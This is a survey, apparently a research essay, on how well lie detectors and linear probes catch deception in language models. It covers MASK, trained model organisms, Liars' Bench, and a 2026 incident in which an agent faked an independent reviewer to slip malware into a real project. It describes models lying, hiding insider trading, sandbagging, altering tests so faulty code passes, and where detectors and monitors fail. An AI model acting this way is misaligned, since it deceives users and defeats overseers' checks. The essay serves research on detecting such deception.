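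Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, labeled every response to an instruction to deceive as deceptive. This is convenient, but models don't always follow instructions well. A second model rated responses for deception from 0 to 100, and those that were supposed to leave out the truth averaged only 80, so some of them may have hidden very little.

In a persona prompt, the researcher assigns the model a character rather than telling it to lie. If the system prompt is "You are a seventeenth-century alchemist" and the user asks whether lead can be turned into gold over a fire, the model will probably answer yes. The answer is false, but a real alchemist might have given it sincerely.

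### Incentives without an instruction

Researchers can also describe a situation in which a lie would help, without telling the model whether to lie. For example, they might tell the model, "You sell used cars and will lose your job unless you sell this one today. Its brakes failed inspection." The user then asks whether the car is safe to drive.

Scheurer and colleagues published a widely used scenario in 2023 in which a model can lie without being told to. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives an inside tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information. The transcript contains the tip, so researchers can see that a denial is false.

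Luikham used many shorter scenarios, each with a true fact and an incentive to hide it. Another language model labelled each answer as honest, containing an invention or leaving something out. Luikham also labelled 120 answers by hand, and his labels matched the model's 85% of the time for invention and 82% for omission.

The model Luikham tested, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, rarely invented anything unless instructed to. It averaged 6 out of 100 for invention in scenarios designed to encourage invention, and 50 for omission in scenarios designed to encourage omission. This resembles the behavior of the *Golden Balls* contestants who misled without saying anything false, but the judge may have exaggerated the gap, because it sometimes counted an answer as an omission for leaving out details the user did not need.

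When only some scenarios produce lies, differences between lies and honest answers may partly reflect differences between the scenarios. Studies of people have a similar problem when participants choose whether to lie, because those who lie may differ in other ways from those who don't. With models, unlike with suspects, researchers can run the same scenario many times and, if the answers vary, compare true and false answers to an identical prompt.

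### Models trained to deceive

Instead of prompting for each lie, researchers can train a model to lie about a particular subject. They call the result a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study to learn about other species. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of them by this procedure:

1. Write a system prompt that describes a hidden behaviour and how to answer questions about it.
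2. Have another model write about 2,000 questions, including some that should not trigger the behaviour.
3. Collect the original model's answers to these and some ordinary trivia questions, with the system prompt in place.
4. Have a third model lightly edit the answers so that they fit the intended behaviour.
5. Remove the system prompt and train the original model on the edited answers.

One of the resulting models treats every user as female. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, it uses feminine word endings. But when the user asks whether it believes they are male or female, it answers that it has no information.

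No prompt contains an instruction to make this denial, so it is uninstructed deception. But the researchers chose the behaviour, and the training examples began as responses to an instruction, so the denials may resemble instructed lies more closely than deception that arises in other ways.

Training a model to say something false doesn't guarantee that it is lying. A model trained to call the sky green might come to represent that as true, or might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of existing model organisms, which are models trained to show a behavior so that researchers can study it. They found limited evidence that most of them held the beliefs their lies were supposed to contradict.

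For their own organisms, the researchers looked at the chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. In the bakery example, the model writes in its reasoning that the user is female, and before the denial it writes that its answer should hide this. They also checked whether the supposed belief affected the model's behavior on new tasks.

Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that this check is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of its answer is itself a form of lie detection. Researchers can use only models whose lies they can already detect somehow. Studies of real suspects have a similar problem, since they can include only solved cases.

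### Deception that arises unasked

Some deception turns up in ordinary use or in tests designed to measure something else. Anthropic, for example, reports a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently gave answers it was unsure of. Such cases come closest to field lies, but researchers must establish that the model was unsure before they can label one as deception.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that apparent lies researchers did not construct can be harder to label than constructed ones, because they have more possible explanations. For example, if an automated grader rewards convincing answers during training, a model may learn to sound convincing without any plan to mislead.

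Evidence of lying is better when a model acts as well as talks. Suppose a coding model alters a test so that its faulty program passes, then reports that it has repaired the program. A researcher can compare the report with the altered file. In an ordinary conversation, the researcher can only compare the model's statements with each other, and if two conflict, it may not be clear which one reflects the model's belief.

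### How MASK separates belief from statement

A false answer can be an honest mistake, so researchers need to find out what a model represents as true. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) define a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pressures it to lie. They use a standard set of test questions to compare that answer with what the model says under pressure.

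One of the researchers' examples is the claim that the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%, which is true. An invented pressure prompt for it might be "You write speeches for a senator who says poverty has almost vanished", followed by a request for a paragraph on the 2020 figures. In separate conversations, the researchers ask about the rate neutrally three times. For yes-or-no claims like this one, they also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief about the claim.

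Another language model then extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the results:

| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Accurate belief? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Yes | Honest |
| Above 5% | Below 5% | Yes | Lie |
| Below 5% | Below 5% | No | Honest |
| Below 5% | Above 5% | No | Lie |
| Above 5% | Avoids the subject | Yes | Evasion |

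The fourth row shows how a model can lie by saying something true. In the third row, the model says something false but counts as honest because it believes what it says.

Ren and colleagues labeled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automated labels 86% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the pressured scenario, whether it had lied. Its answers matched the benchmark's labels in 84% of the cases labeled as lies or honest answers.

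When the benchmark appeared in early 2025, ten prominent models lied at rates from 27% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63% (Grok 2). Newer models do much better. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 tests, gives honesty rates of 95.4% for Claude Mythos Preview, 90.3% for Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Sonnet 4.6. The top score on the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses 500 unpublished examples, is 96.3%. It was already 96.1% in September 2025, according to Scale AI's *MASK* page, so the test has little room left to distinguish the best models.

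These leaderboard scores are the percentage of responses that are not lies, so they also count evasions and cases where the model has no consistent belief. Scale Labs says these make up about 25–35% of responses, depending on the model. If a model that scores 96% falls within that range, it answers honestly only 61–71% of the time. The forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* objects that a model could therefore improve its score by becoming more evasive or less consistent. The benchmark's creators acknowledge in their own post, also titled *The MASK Benchmark*, that they count lies of omission as evasion.

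The scores also mix instructed and uninstructed lies. Scale Labs says that 15–25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of the disinformation prompts, explicitly ask the model to contradict its belief. The rest apply pressure indirectly. A single percentage can't show whether a model has stopped lying on request, stopped lying for advantage, or both.

Companies already use the results. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) uses MASK to measure how often the model knowingly makes false statements. Earlier that year, according to the post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI had set a limit of 50% for dishonest responses and then released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company argued that this was not a serious concern because it expected few people to use a coding model as a general assistant.

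### Complying, acting or believing

Ren and colleagues define a lie as a statement that contradicts the model's belief and that the model intends the listener to accept. Their procedure checks whether a statement contradicts the belief but relies on the scenario to produce the intent. Smith and colleagues doubt that scenarios reliably do this.

Some researchers compare models to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may understand that whining misleads its owner, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. One clue is whether it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. Researchers can test a model similarly by changing what the user knows. If the model gives the same false answer to a user who has just stated the correct one, it probably isn't trying to change that user's beliefs.

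A false answer can also be a clumsy attempt to follow instructions. In one test, the user asks a multiple-choice question about viruses, says that the correct answer will help build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter in reply. Researchers had intended to label a wrong letter as a lie. But Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. Because the model revealed this straight away, it was probably not trying to deceive the user. It may have been trying to refuse while still supplying the letter.

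Role-play creates a different ambiguity because a model that says something false in character may be acting, which isn't lying if the audience knows it is a performance. In one MASK scenario, the model plays a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance and described its own posture and steady gaze, as if it were writing a story.

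Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether the MASK prompts looked like prompts from real use. Most of the models rated most categories of MASK prompts much less plausible than real prompts. When asked who had probably written the MASK prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed an AI researcher. These questions may themselves have raised the suspicion, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, so the answers don't show that the models treated the scenarios as fiction from the start.

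GPT-4o's admissions of lying don't settle the matter either. An actor who has left the stage will also agree that his lines were false.

Finally, the prompt may change what the model represents as true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model made by another company, and found it very hard to get the model to say otherwise. But after a MASK scenario, simply inviting it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again. They concluded that the Qwen prompt had probably changed Gemini's belief about its identity. If so, "I am Qwen" was an honest error, and a researcher who used the model's usual answer as ground truth would wrongly label it a lie.

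Reading the chain of thought helps identify deception when a model writes out its plan to deceive. However, a researcher who relies on it will label any deception the model doesn't write about as honest. A detector trained on those labels might learn to recognise talk about deception and miss deception without it.

Strategic lies are those a model tells because of the effect they will have on someone's beliefs. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody yet has enough well-labelled strategic lies to find out whether detectors trained on simple lies will fail on them. Their case studies cover few models, so they can't show how common each kind of mislabelling is.

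### Eight probes and fifteen personas

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) includes a large test of role-play that gives some idea of what probes respond to when a model acts a part. The researchers wrote prompts for 15 personas, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a citizen from *Star Trek*. Three models each answered 1,486 yes-or-no questions twice, once as the persona and once as a helpful assistant, giving 8,916 responses. A language model filtered the answers, and the first author then reviewed those that remained.

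The researchers counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently said as an ordinary assistant, so they didn't have to decide what a role-playing model believes. By this standard, a model that says the Earth is flat while playing a flat-earther is lying. The researchers reasoned that a falsehood can harm users whatever its cause.

They then tested eight probes from earlier work. When each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, six did fairly well or better on Llama 3.3 70B, with AUCs between 0.63 and 0.94. But every false answer followed a persona prompt and every true one followed the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt.

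To remove this clue, the researchers placed both answers after the persona prompt. One probe's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.33, so the probe usually gave the true answer the higher score for lying. Another probe, trained on pairs of true and false answers to the same prompt, kept an AUC of about 0.90.

Another test helps explain the failures. The researchers asked the model for a sum such as 7 + 6 and told it to put the answer in square brackets. They then compared the correct answer in the wrong brackets, "(13)", with a wrong answer in the right brackets, "[11]". Seven of the eight probes had AUCs below 0.4, so they tended to rate the correct answer that broke the instruction as the lie. The eighth did well on this test but gave reversed results in others.

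These probes therefore seem to respond partly to disobedience. This is a serious problem for instructed deception, where the false answer is the obedient one. The equivalent mistake in psychology would be to treat a cue that shows whether a student is following the experimenter's instructions as a sign of lying.

Von Klinski and colleagues also trained a new probe on examples that included correct answers given against instructions. Its AUC was 0.98 when both answers followed the persona prompt. It also scored perfectly on the bracket test, but they had designed its training to remove that confusion. Other confusions probably remain. On Gemma 4 31B, one of the older probes scored almost perfectly on the bracket test and two similar tests, but only 0.17 on the personas.

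### What an incentive in a prompt can do

The comparison with human stakes works best for experiments on how often people lie. AI researchers can change the reward described in a scenario and count the extra false answers, just as economists can change the payment for reporting a high die roll and count the extra sixes. AI researchers can also combine a large reward with an instruction to lie, which would give a counterpart to the high-stakes sanctioned lies missing from Hartwig and Bond's meta-analysis.

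The comparison is much weaker for theories of how stakes change a liar's behaviour. Leakage depends on fear, and motivational impairment depends on a strong wish to be believed. A prompt such as "You will be shut down if this fails" need not produce either in a language model. It may only make certain continuations more likely, as it would in a story about a robot facing shutdown.

Psychologists can assume that a suspect doesn't want to go to prison. Smith and colleagues point out that we can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because we know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety. Researchers are unsure of both a language model's beliefs and its goals, if it has any. They also can't rely on a manipulation check like the one Woodworth and colleagues gave their students, because a model's report that it cares about the outcome may itself be dishonest.

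Ren and colleagues found some evidence that lying is linked to something like preferences. They had models choose between outcomes such as returning a lost wallet and falsifying a financial report. Models that favoured the honest outcomes more strongly tended to lie less on MASK. This makes it more plausible that lying reflects a stable tendency, but it doesn't show that a reward in a prompt gives a model a motive.

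Rewards in training have a more direct effect than a bonus promised in a prompt, because they change the model itself, while the bonus is never paid. But a model rewarded for deception during training is not necessarily seeking a reward when it deceives. Smith and colleagues compare this to evolution, which favours animals that leave more descendants without making them think about descendants.

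## Whether detectors tested on instructed lies catch uninstructed ones

Psychologists need real cases with reliable ground truth to test whether a formula fitted to data from students works on suspects, and such cases are scarce. The equivalent test is easier to run on language models. A researcher trains a probe on instructed lies, then applies it, without retraining, to lies that no prompt asked for. Several teams have done this since 2025, with results ranging from nearly perfect to no better than chance.

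### Scenarios that reward a lie

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built probes that several later studies use for comparison. The probes read the activations of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to von Klinski and colleagues, one training set placed the same true scientific statements after an instruction to be honest and after an instruction to be dishonest, so only the instruction distinguished the "honest" examples from the "deceptive" ones. A second training set used short role-plays in which a character had a reason either to tell the truth or to deceive someone.

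The researchers then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including the trading bot that hides its inside tip. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that logistic regression, which fits a weighted sum to separate two classes, was the best of several methods at telling deceptive responses from unrelated conversations, but that the methods did about equally well at telling deceptive responses from honest ones.

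The main result was that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt the probe and could reproduce this performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. A response's score is the average of the scores of its tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary responses and set the threshold at the score that 1% of those tokens exceed. It should have used the score that 1% of the responses exceed.

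When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the share of role-play lies that the probe caught fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low and flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses. The correction doesn't affect the probe's AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, and it doesn't show how many of the trading bot's lies the probe would catch.

A smaller model gave weaker results. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) describes a probe trained on the same role-play lies in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Its AUC was 0.874 when the trading bot confirmed its story, 0.706 when the bot first reported the trade, and 0.606 when a model deliberately did badly on a test. Restricting the probe to selected parts of the activations raised the AUC to 0.881 for the first report and 0.662 for the test. A search for the best possible selection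 reached 0.929 and 0.832, so the activations contained more information about these lies than the original probe used.

Luikham tested transfer in both directions, again with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses cleared. Guessing scores 0.5.

| Probe trained on | Probe tested on | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
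|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | Instructed lies | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Uninstructed lies | Instructed lies | 0.980 | 0.999 |
| Uninstructed lies | Uninstructed lies | 0.934 | 0.981 |
| Instructed lies | Uninstructed lies | 0.893 | 0.918 |

A probe trained only on instructed lies did about four percentage points worse on uninstructed lies than one trained to detect them. This is the most encouraging result so far, but Luikham tried training and applying the probes at different points in the text, and the bottom row comes from the combination that worked best.

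The probe failed to transfer from instructed to uninstructed lies when it also had to identify the type of deception. After training on instructed lies, it correctly classified 99.5% of honest responses but only 16% of uninstructed inventions and 39% of uninstructed omissions. A probe trained on uninstructed lies correctly classified 93% of the inventions and 77% of the omissions. Luikham's results come from a single model. Another model wrote the scenarios, whose realism nobody has checked, and a third labelled the uninstructed responses.

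Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) report a much larger gap in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*. In each scenario, they gave a model some ordinary facts and one sensitive fact, such as a security breach, then asked a question to which the sensitive fact was relevant. They collected a truthful and a deceptive response to each scenario. They got most of the deceptive responses by instructing the model to deceive, but sometimes it deceived without being told to. In the test data, 271 of 2,979 deceptive responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were uninstructed, as were 122 of 2,928 from a 70-billion-parameter one.

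Across all these responses, the probes had AUCs of 0.94 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one, but over 90% of the lies were instructed. Hollinsworth and colleagues therefore analyzed instructed and uninstructed lies separately. They also calculated a paired AUC, the probability that a deceptive response scores higher than the truthful response to the same scenario. This prevents a probe from doing well just because some scenarios produce more lies than others.

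| Model | Source of the probe's training responses | Paired AUC, uninstructed lies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | The model itself | 0.61 |
| Llama 8B | An existing dataset | 0.54 |
| Llama 70B | The model itself | 0.72 |
| Llama 70B | An existing dataset | 0.53 |

For instructed lies, the paired AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00. At the threshold the team used in practice, the probe flagged 9% of the smaller model's uninstructed lies (about 24 of 271) and 2% of the larger model's (two or three of 122).

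Such misses could do harm during training. The team was testing a method in which a probe flags responses for an expensive, reliable reviewer to check, while a cheap, easily fooled reviewer handles the rest. The simulated cheap reviewer preferred an unflagged lie to the truth about 73% of the time. A developer using the method could therefore train a model to tell the lies the probe misses.

But Hollinsworth and colleagues don't think the result is strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle. In one scenario, a religious leader asks a logistics system how safe donation shipments have been. The system knows that explosives disguised as religious artefacts got through a checkpoint and that terrorists later used them. The truthful and the "deceptive" response both admit, in almost the same words, that explosives got through, and the probe gave both a score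 of 0.09. In another scenario, the deceptive response exaggerates how well a food delivery programme is doing but also admits that the last shipment was 40% short.

### Denials of knowledge

The lies in those scenarios concern facts that stand in the prompt. Other tests use lies about the model itself, such as a denial that it knows something. Cooney and colleagues compared four detectors on their 13 trained models, which deny a hidden behaviour or belief when a user asks about it, and on their set of instructed lies about trivia:

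- The Apollo probe is the one that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained on honest and dishonest instructions.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model "did you lie in the last message?" and reads its activations as it answers yes or no. Its training examples are instructed lies about which country a city is in.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards yes or no.
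- The chain-of-thought judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the response and any written reasoning but not the system prompt.

On instructed lies, all four detectors did better with more capable models. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a model's capability and a detector's balanced accuracy ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The researchers then used instructed lies to retrain the first three detectors for each of the 13 trained models. The table compares the detectors' median scores on these models with their scores on instructed lies from the models before the extra training.

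| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUC, instructed | AUC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge did best on the trained liars, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. However, Cooney and colleagues kept only responses in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, which favours the judge because it could often read the truth there. On instructed lies from Llama 3.3 70B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, the judge scored 0.53.

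The Did-You-Lie probe clearly beats the Apollo probe on trained liars in balanced accuracy, but their AUCs are the same, so most of the difference seems to come from the threshold. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it flagged 1% of responses to ordinary requests. If every response from a trained liar scores lower than ordinary responses do, almost nothing will cross the threshold, even if the lies still score higher than the truths. Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier for human judges, an AUC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 with the best threshold. The Did-You-Lie probe came close to that, while the Apollo probe lost most of its ability to separate lies from truths because of where its threshold was set. An interviewer who judges suspects by a cutoff chosen for students has the same problem.

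*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) covers a wider range of lies. Its seven datasets contain 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models. One dataset consists of instructed lies, and others include insider trading, a persuasion game, and models trained to keep a secret. At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary responses, probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions performed close to chance on most of the datasets.

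The hardest dataset concerns dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon. The researchers first show that a model can answer a multiple-choice question on the subject, then ask whether it knows the answer, and some models deny it. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report in *The Geometry of Lies* that one of the benchmark's own probes had an AUC of 0.12 on these denials, so it usually gave honest responses higher scores for lying than the denials. A probe trained in the same way on a different layer of the network ranked the responses well, but at the 1% threshold it flagged none of the lies.

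The wording of the responses also makes this dataset misleading. Of Llama's 139 lies, 125 deny knowing the answer, whereas many of the honest responses admit to knowing it. A detector that flagged every denial would have an AUC of 0.916 without any information about what the model knows. Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked separately at 190 responses with identical wording, "I do not know the answer." The model did know the answer in 78 of these and did not in the other 112.

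They also built a detector trained without any lies. They inserted the same denial after 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places, and measured how the activations differed between the two sets. This "knowledge direction" separated lies from identically worded honest denials on two of the benchmark's four models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth. Detectors based on honest and deceptive characters mostly did no better than random directions on these responses.

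To limit false alarms, Al Zami and colleagues set the threshold separately for each dataset so that detectors flagged 1% of its honest responses. Across the whole benchmark, none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

Training on more varied lies may help, and may matter more than varying the instructions. On Llama, leaving out the dataset of dangerous knowledge, a probe trained on all the other available datasets at once had an average AUC of about 0.92, about as good as the best character-based detector. But when Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on a more varied set of instructions, its median balanced accuracy on instructed lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81.

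More access to a model does not reliably help detectors catch unfamiliar kinds of lie. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, used *Liars' Bench* to compare detectors that could see only a model's text with detectors that could see one or more layers of its activations. For kinds of lie that were in the training data, access to a single layer brought most of the benefit. For kinds that were not, access to more layers sometimes did not help, although a larger probe did. Extra layers may give a probe more features that happen to fit its training lies but fail on others.

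### Why the studies disagree

Luikham and Hollinsworth's team each tested similar models on lies about facts in a prompt, so the gap between an AUC of 0.92 and one near 0.5 needs explaining. One difference is that Luikham compared lies with honest responses to other scenarios, so a probe could do well by recognising scenarios that tend to produce lies. A paired AUC rules out this shortcut.

However, Luikham's results suggest that this advantage was small. A probe that read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, predicted whether the response would be deceptive barely better than chance (balanced accuracy 0.53). If some scenarios were easy to recognise as likely to produce lies, the probe should have done better.

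The lies themselves are a more likely cause. Luikham used separate lists of scenarios to draw out inventions and omissions, then filtered the labelled responses before training, which may have removed many borderline cases. In Hollinsworth and colleagues' data, a response could count as deceptive even though it disclosed the damaging fact.

This explanation doesn't fit the studies with the worst results on lies about the model itself, since a flat denial is hardly borderline. There are three broader explanations: probes may detect the instruction instead of the lie, uninstructed lies may be subtler, or they may be labeled less accurately. Each explains some of the results.

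### Whether probes detect the instruction

The Apollo probe's training examples differ only in the instruction, so it could easily have learned to recognise instructions to deceive. Von Klinski and colleagues found that most of the older probes rated a correct but disobedient answer as the lie, which shows that obedience affects what probes detect. In another of their tests, earlier examples in the conversation reward wrong answers, making a wrong answer more probable than the right one. The Apollo probe's AUC on this test was 0.40. This suggests that the probe also responds to how expected an answer is, and in ordinary conversations the expected answer is usually the true one.

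If the Apollo probe mainly detected instructions to lie, it should do well whenever a prompt contains one. Cooney and colleagues tested this with the secret about the user's gender. Instead of training a model to keep the secret, they told it the user's gender in a system prompt and instructed it to deny knowing. Even with this instruction, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.50 and its AUC only 0.68, and the unrelated-questions classifier did about as badly.

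The test isn't quite conclusive, because the system prompt presented the denial as a policy and never told the model to be dishonest. A probe that had learned to recognise the idea of dishonesty might not respond to such a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe, by contrast, kept a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUC of at least 0.90 when the prompt asked for the denial, and got worse only when training had instilled the denial. Something about the trained lie therefore seems to affect that probe.

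Luikham's best transfer result also counts against the idea that learning from an instruction makes a probe useless. The probe was trained on activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had lied, so it could only learn to distinguish instructions to deceive from instructions to be honest. It still detected uninstructed lies with a balanced accuracy of 0.893.

The model may therefore represent an instruction to deceive in a similar way to its own deception. Luikham measured the cosine between the activation directions that marked instructed and uninstructed lies. The cosine is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Over the response tokens, it was 0.52 for inventions and 0.44 for omissions, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance.

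Changing the model's activations gave further evidence that instructed and uninstructed lies are linked. When Luikham added a direction derived from instructed lies in scenarios with no instruction to lie, the average rating for invention rose from 6 to 85 out of 100. Subtracting the corresponding direction for omission reduced the average rating for omission from 50 to 17. But the overlap is partial, and a probe can still put most of its weight on what instructed and uninstructed lies don't share.

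Training on instructions can't fully explain Hollinsworth and colleagues' results either. They trained some of their probes on an existing dataset that pairs a truthful and a deceptive response to the same prompt, so the prompt doesn't indicate which response is deceptive. These probes still caught instructed lies and missed uninstructed ones.

### Whether uninstructed lies are subtler

A model instructed to deceive has good reason to do it thoroughly, while one that merely has an incentive might distort the truth only slightly or leave something out, giving a probe less to detect. This fits the examples that Hollinsworth and colleagues published. It could also explain why Luikham's probes transferred better from uninstructed lies to instructed ones than in the other direction, since a probe that can detect subtle deception should easily detect blatant deception.

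Luikham offers this explanation and a second one. A judge's labels for uninstructed lies contain errors, and a probe trained on those labels may be less able to rely on quirks of a particular dataset. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Subtle lies can still be detectable. Luikham's probe reached 0.934 on uninstructed lies after training on other uninstructed lies, so those responses contained a usable signal. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train a probe on uninstructed lies alone, so they have no equivalent figure. If such a probe also scored close to 0.5 on their data, the likely cause would be subtlety or bad labels. If it scored well, the original probes must have learned the wrong features.

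Uninstructed lies are not always subtler than instructed ones. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared models given only an incentive to lie with models instructed to lie. Omission, invented policies and coercion were all less common in the uninstructed lies. The clearest difference was how often the models lied. In the lowest-trust condition, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied 9% of the time with an incentive alone and 88% of the time with an instruction, while the rates for DeepSeek V4 Pro were 53% and 86%. However, the instructed prompts also contained a deceptive role and worked examples of deception, which may explain the wider range of tactics in the instructed lies.

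A false denial of knowledge is hard to detect, even though its wording is blunt, because an honest model might also say "I do not know the answer." A detector therefore has to find out what the model knows. The probes that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested faced a different difficulty, because the truth was in the prompt and the lie stayed close to it. An improvement that helps with one of these problems, such as the knowledge direction, may not help with the other.

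### Whether the labels are worse

Labels for uninstructed lies are likely to contain more errors than labels for instructed ones, even if the same judge assigns both. Suppose the judge correctly labels 90% of deceptive responses and 90% of truthful ones. Of 1,000 responses to an instruction to lie, perhaps 900 are deceptive. The judge labels 810 of these as lies, along with 10 of the 100 truthful responses, so about 1% of its "lie" labels are wrong. Of 1,000 responses without such an instruction, perhaps only 100 are deceptive. The judge labels 90 of these as lies, along with 90 of the 900 truthful responses, so half of its "lie" labels are wrong.

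The numbers in this paragraph are invented. The judge that Hollinsworth and colleagues used to evaluate their models agreed with human labels 86% of the time. They also tested the judge with two versions of its instructions on 200 responses from the 8-billion-parameter model, and it labeled 27 of them differently. A person who examined those 27 called nine deceptive, 11 truthful and seven ambiguous.

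Mislabelling alone could produce this study's paired AUCs only if it were very common. If real uninstructed lies had a paired AUC of 0.95 and truthful responses mislabelled as lies had one of 0.5, about half of the 70-billion-parameter model's supposed lies would have to be mislabelled to bring the average down to 0.72. For the smaller model's 0.61, the share would be about three-quarters. The published examples make a high share plausible, but nobody has measured it yet.

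One dataset in *Liars' Bench*, where models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, has a related problem. Cooney and colleagues checked the questions with a model trained to help without refusing. It flagged 20% as having the wrong answer marked correct, and another 10% as having several correct answers, an ambiguous one or none. For Llama 3.3 70B's responses, it disagreed with the official answer in 34% of those labelled lies but only 13% of those labelled honest. If those 34% are not lies, a perfect detector would appear to miss a third of the lies in this dataset.

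Random label errors pull an AUC towards 0.5 but can't push it below that, so they don't explain the AUC of 0.12 on denials of dangerous knowledge. That probe must have relied on something that usually accompanies lying in its training data but accompanies honesty here.

Poor labels are also unlikely to explain the results on the trained liars, because Cooney and colleagues checked those models' beliefs more thoroughly than most studies have. The Apollo probe's AUC still fell from 0.91 to 0.75, and the unrelated-questions classifier's fell from 0.93 to 0.62. Some of the hidden beliefs also affected behaviour on new tasks. For example, when a question required the model to assume the user's gender, the trained versions of the two base models showed the intended belief in 60% and 78% of cases. The remaining responses don't prove that the belief was missing, since a model could often answer such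 questions without using it, but they leave open the possibility that some denials were trained reflexes, which a lie detector shouldn't flag.

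## Uninstructed deception observed in AI systems

In 2026, developers and outside testers reported several cases in which a model misled someone, or tried to, during work that had another purpose. These cases resemble recordings of police suspects in that nobody asked for the deception and researchers had to establish afterwards what was false. As with solved crimes, the reported cases include only deception that someone noticed.

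### The false reviewer

The best-documented case comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced models can do. In July 2026 it ran a hacking exercise in which AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out long tasks) had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

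In August, UK AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent had apparently mistaken the project for part of the exercise. Willison (2026), a software developer, reproduces some of what it wrote. When a member of the public warned that the proposed change contained malware, the agent replied that nothing in it downloaded or executed anything. It then used a second account, posing as another person, to say it had reviewed the code and seen no malware, and used the first account to thank the second for its "independent verification".

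UK AISI had records of both accounts' activity, so it could tell that the reviewer was fake. It also had the model's reasoning. According to a summary of it, the agent planned to wait a few minutes before posting the second comment so that the comment would look independent. This is unusually good evidence that the agent was trying to change what readers believed, since the delay had no other obvious use. The same agent left a fake automated message telling other AI agents that the project had approved the change. In fact, a human maintainer rejected the change, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

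UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in ten of the exercise's 122 runs, which used seven models. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 21% rate for Mythos 5 is the share of runs with unsanctioned actions, not the rate of deception. Most of the 19 actions UK AISI counted were part of one agent's sustained effort, and some behaviour, such as publicly offering to collaborate with other agents, need not deceive anyone. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

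UK AISI discovered this because its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. An agent that deceived people without setting off an alarm might have gone undetected. UK AISI has scanned about 40,000 older transcripts for such cases, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Inaccurate reports and hidden shortcuts

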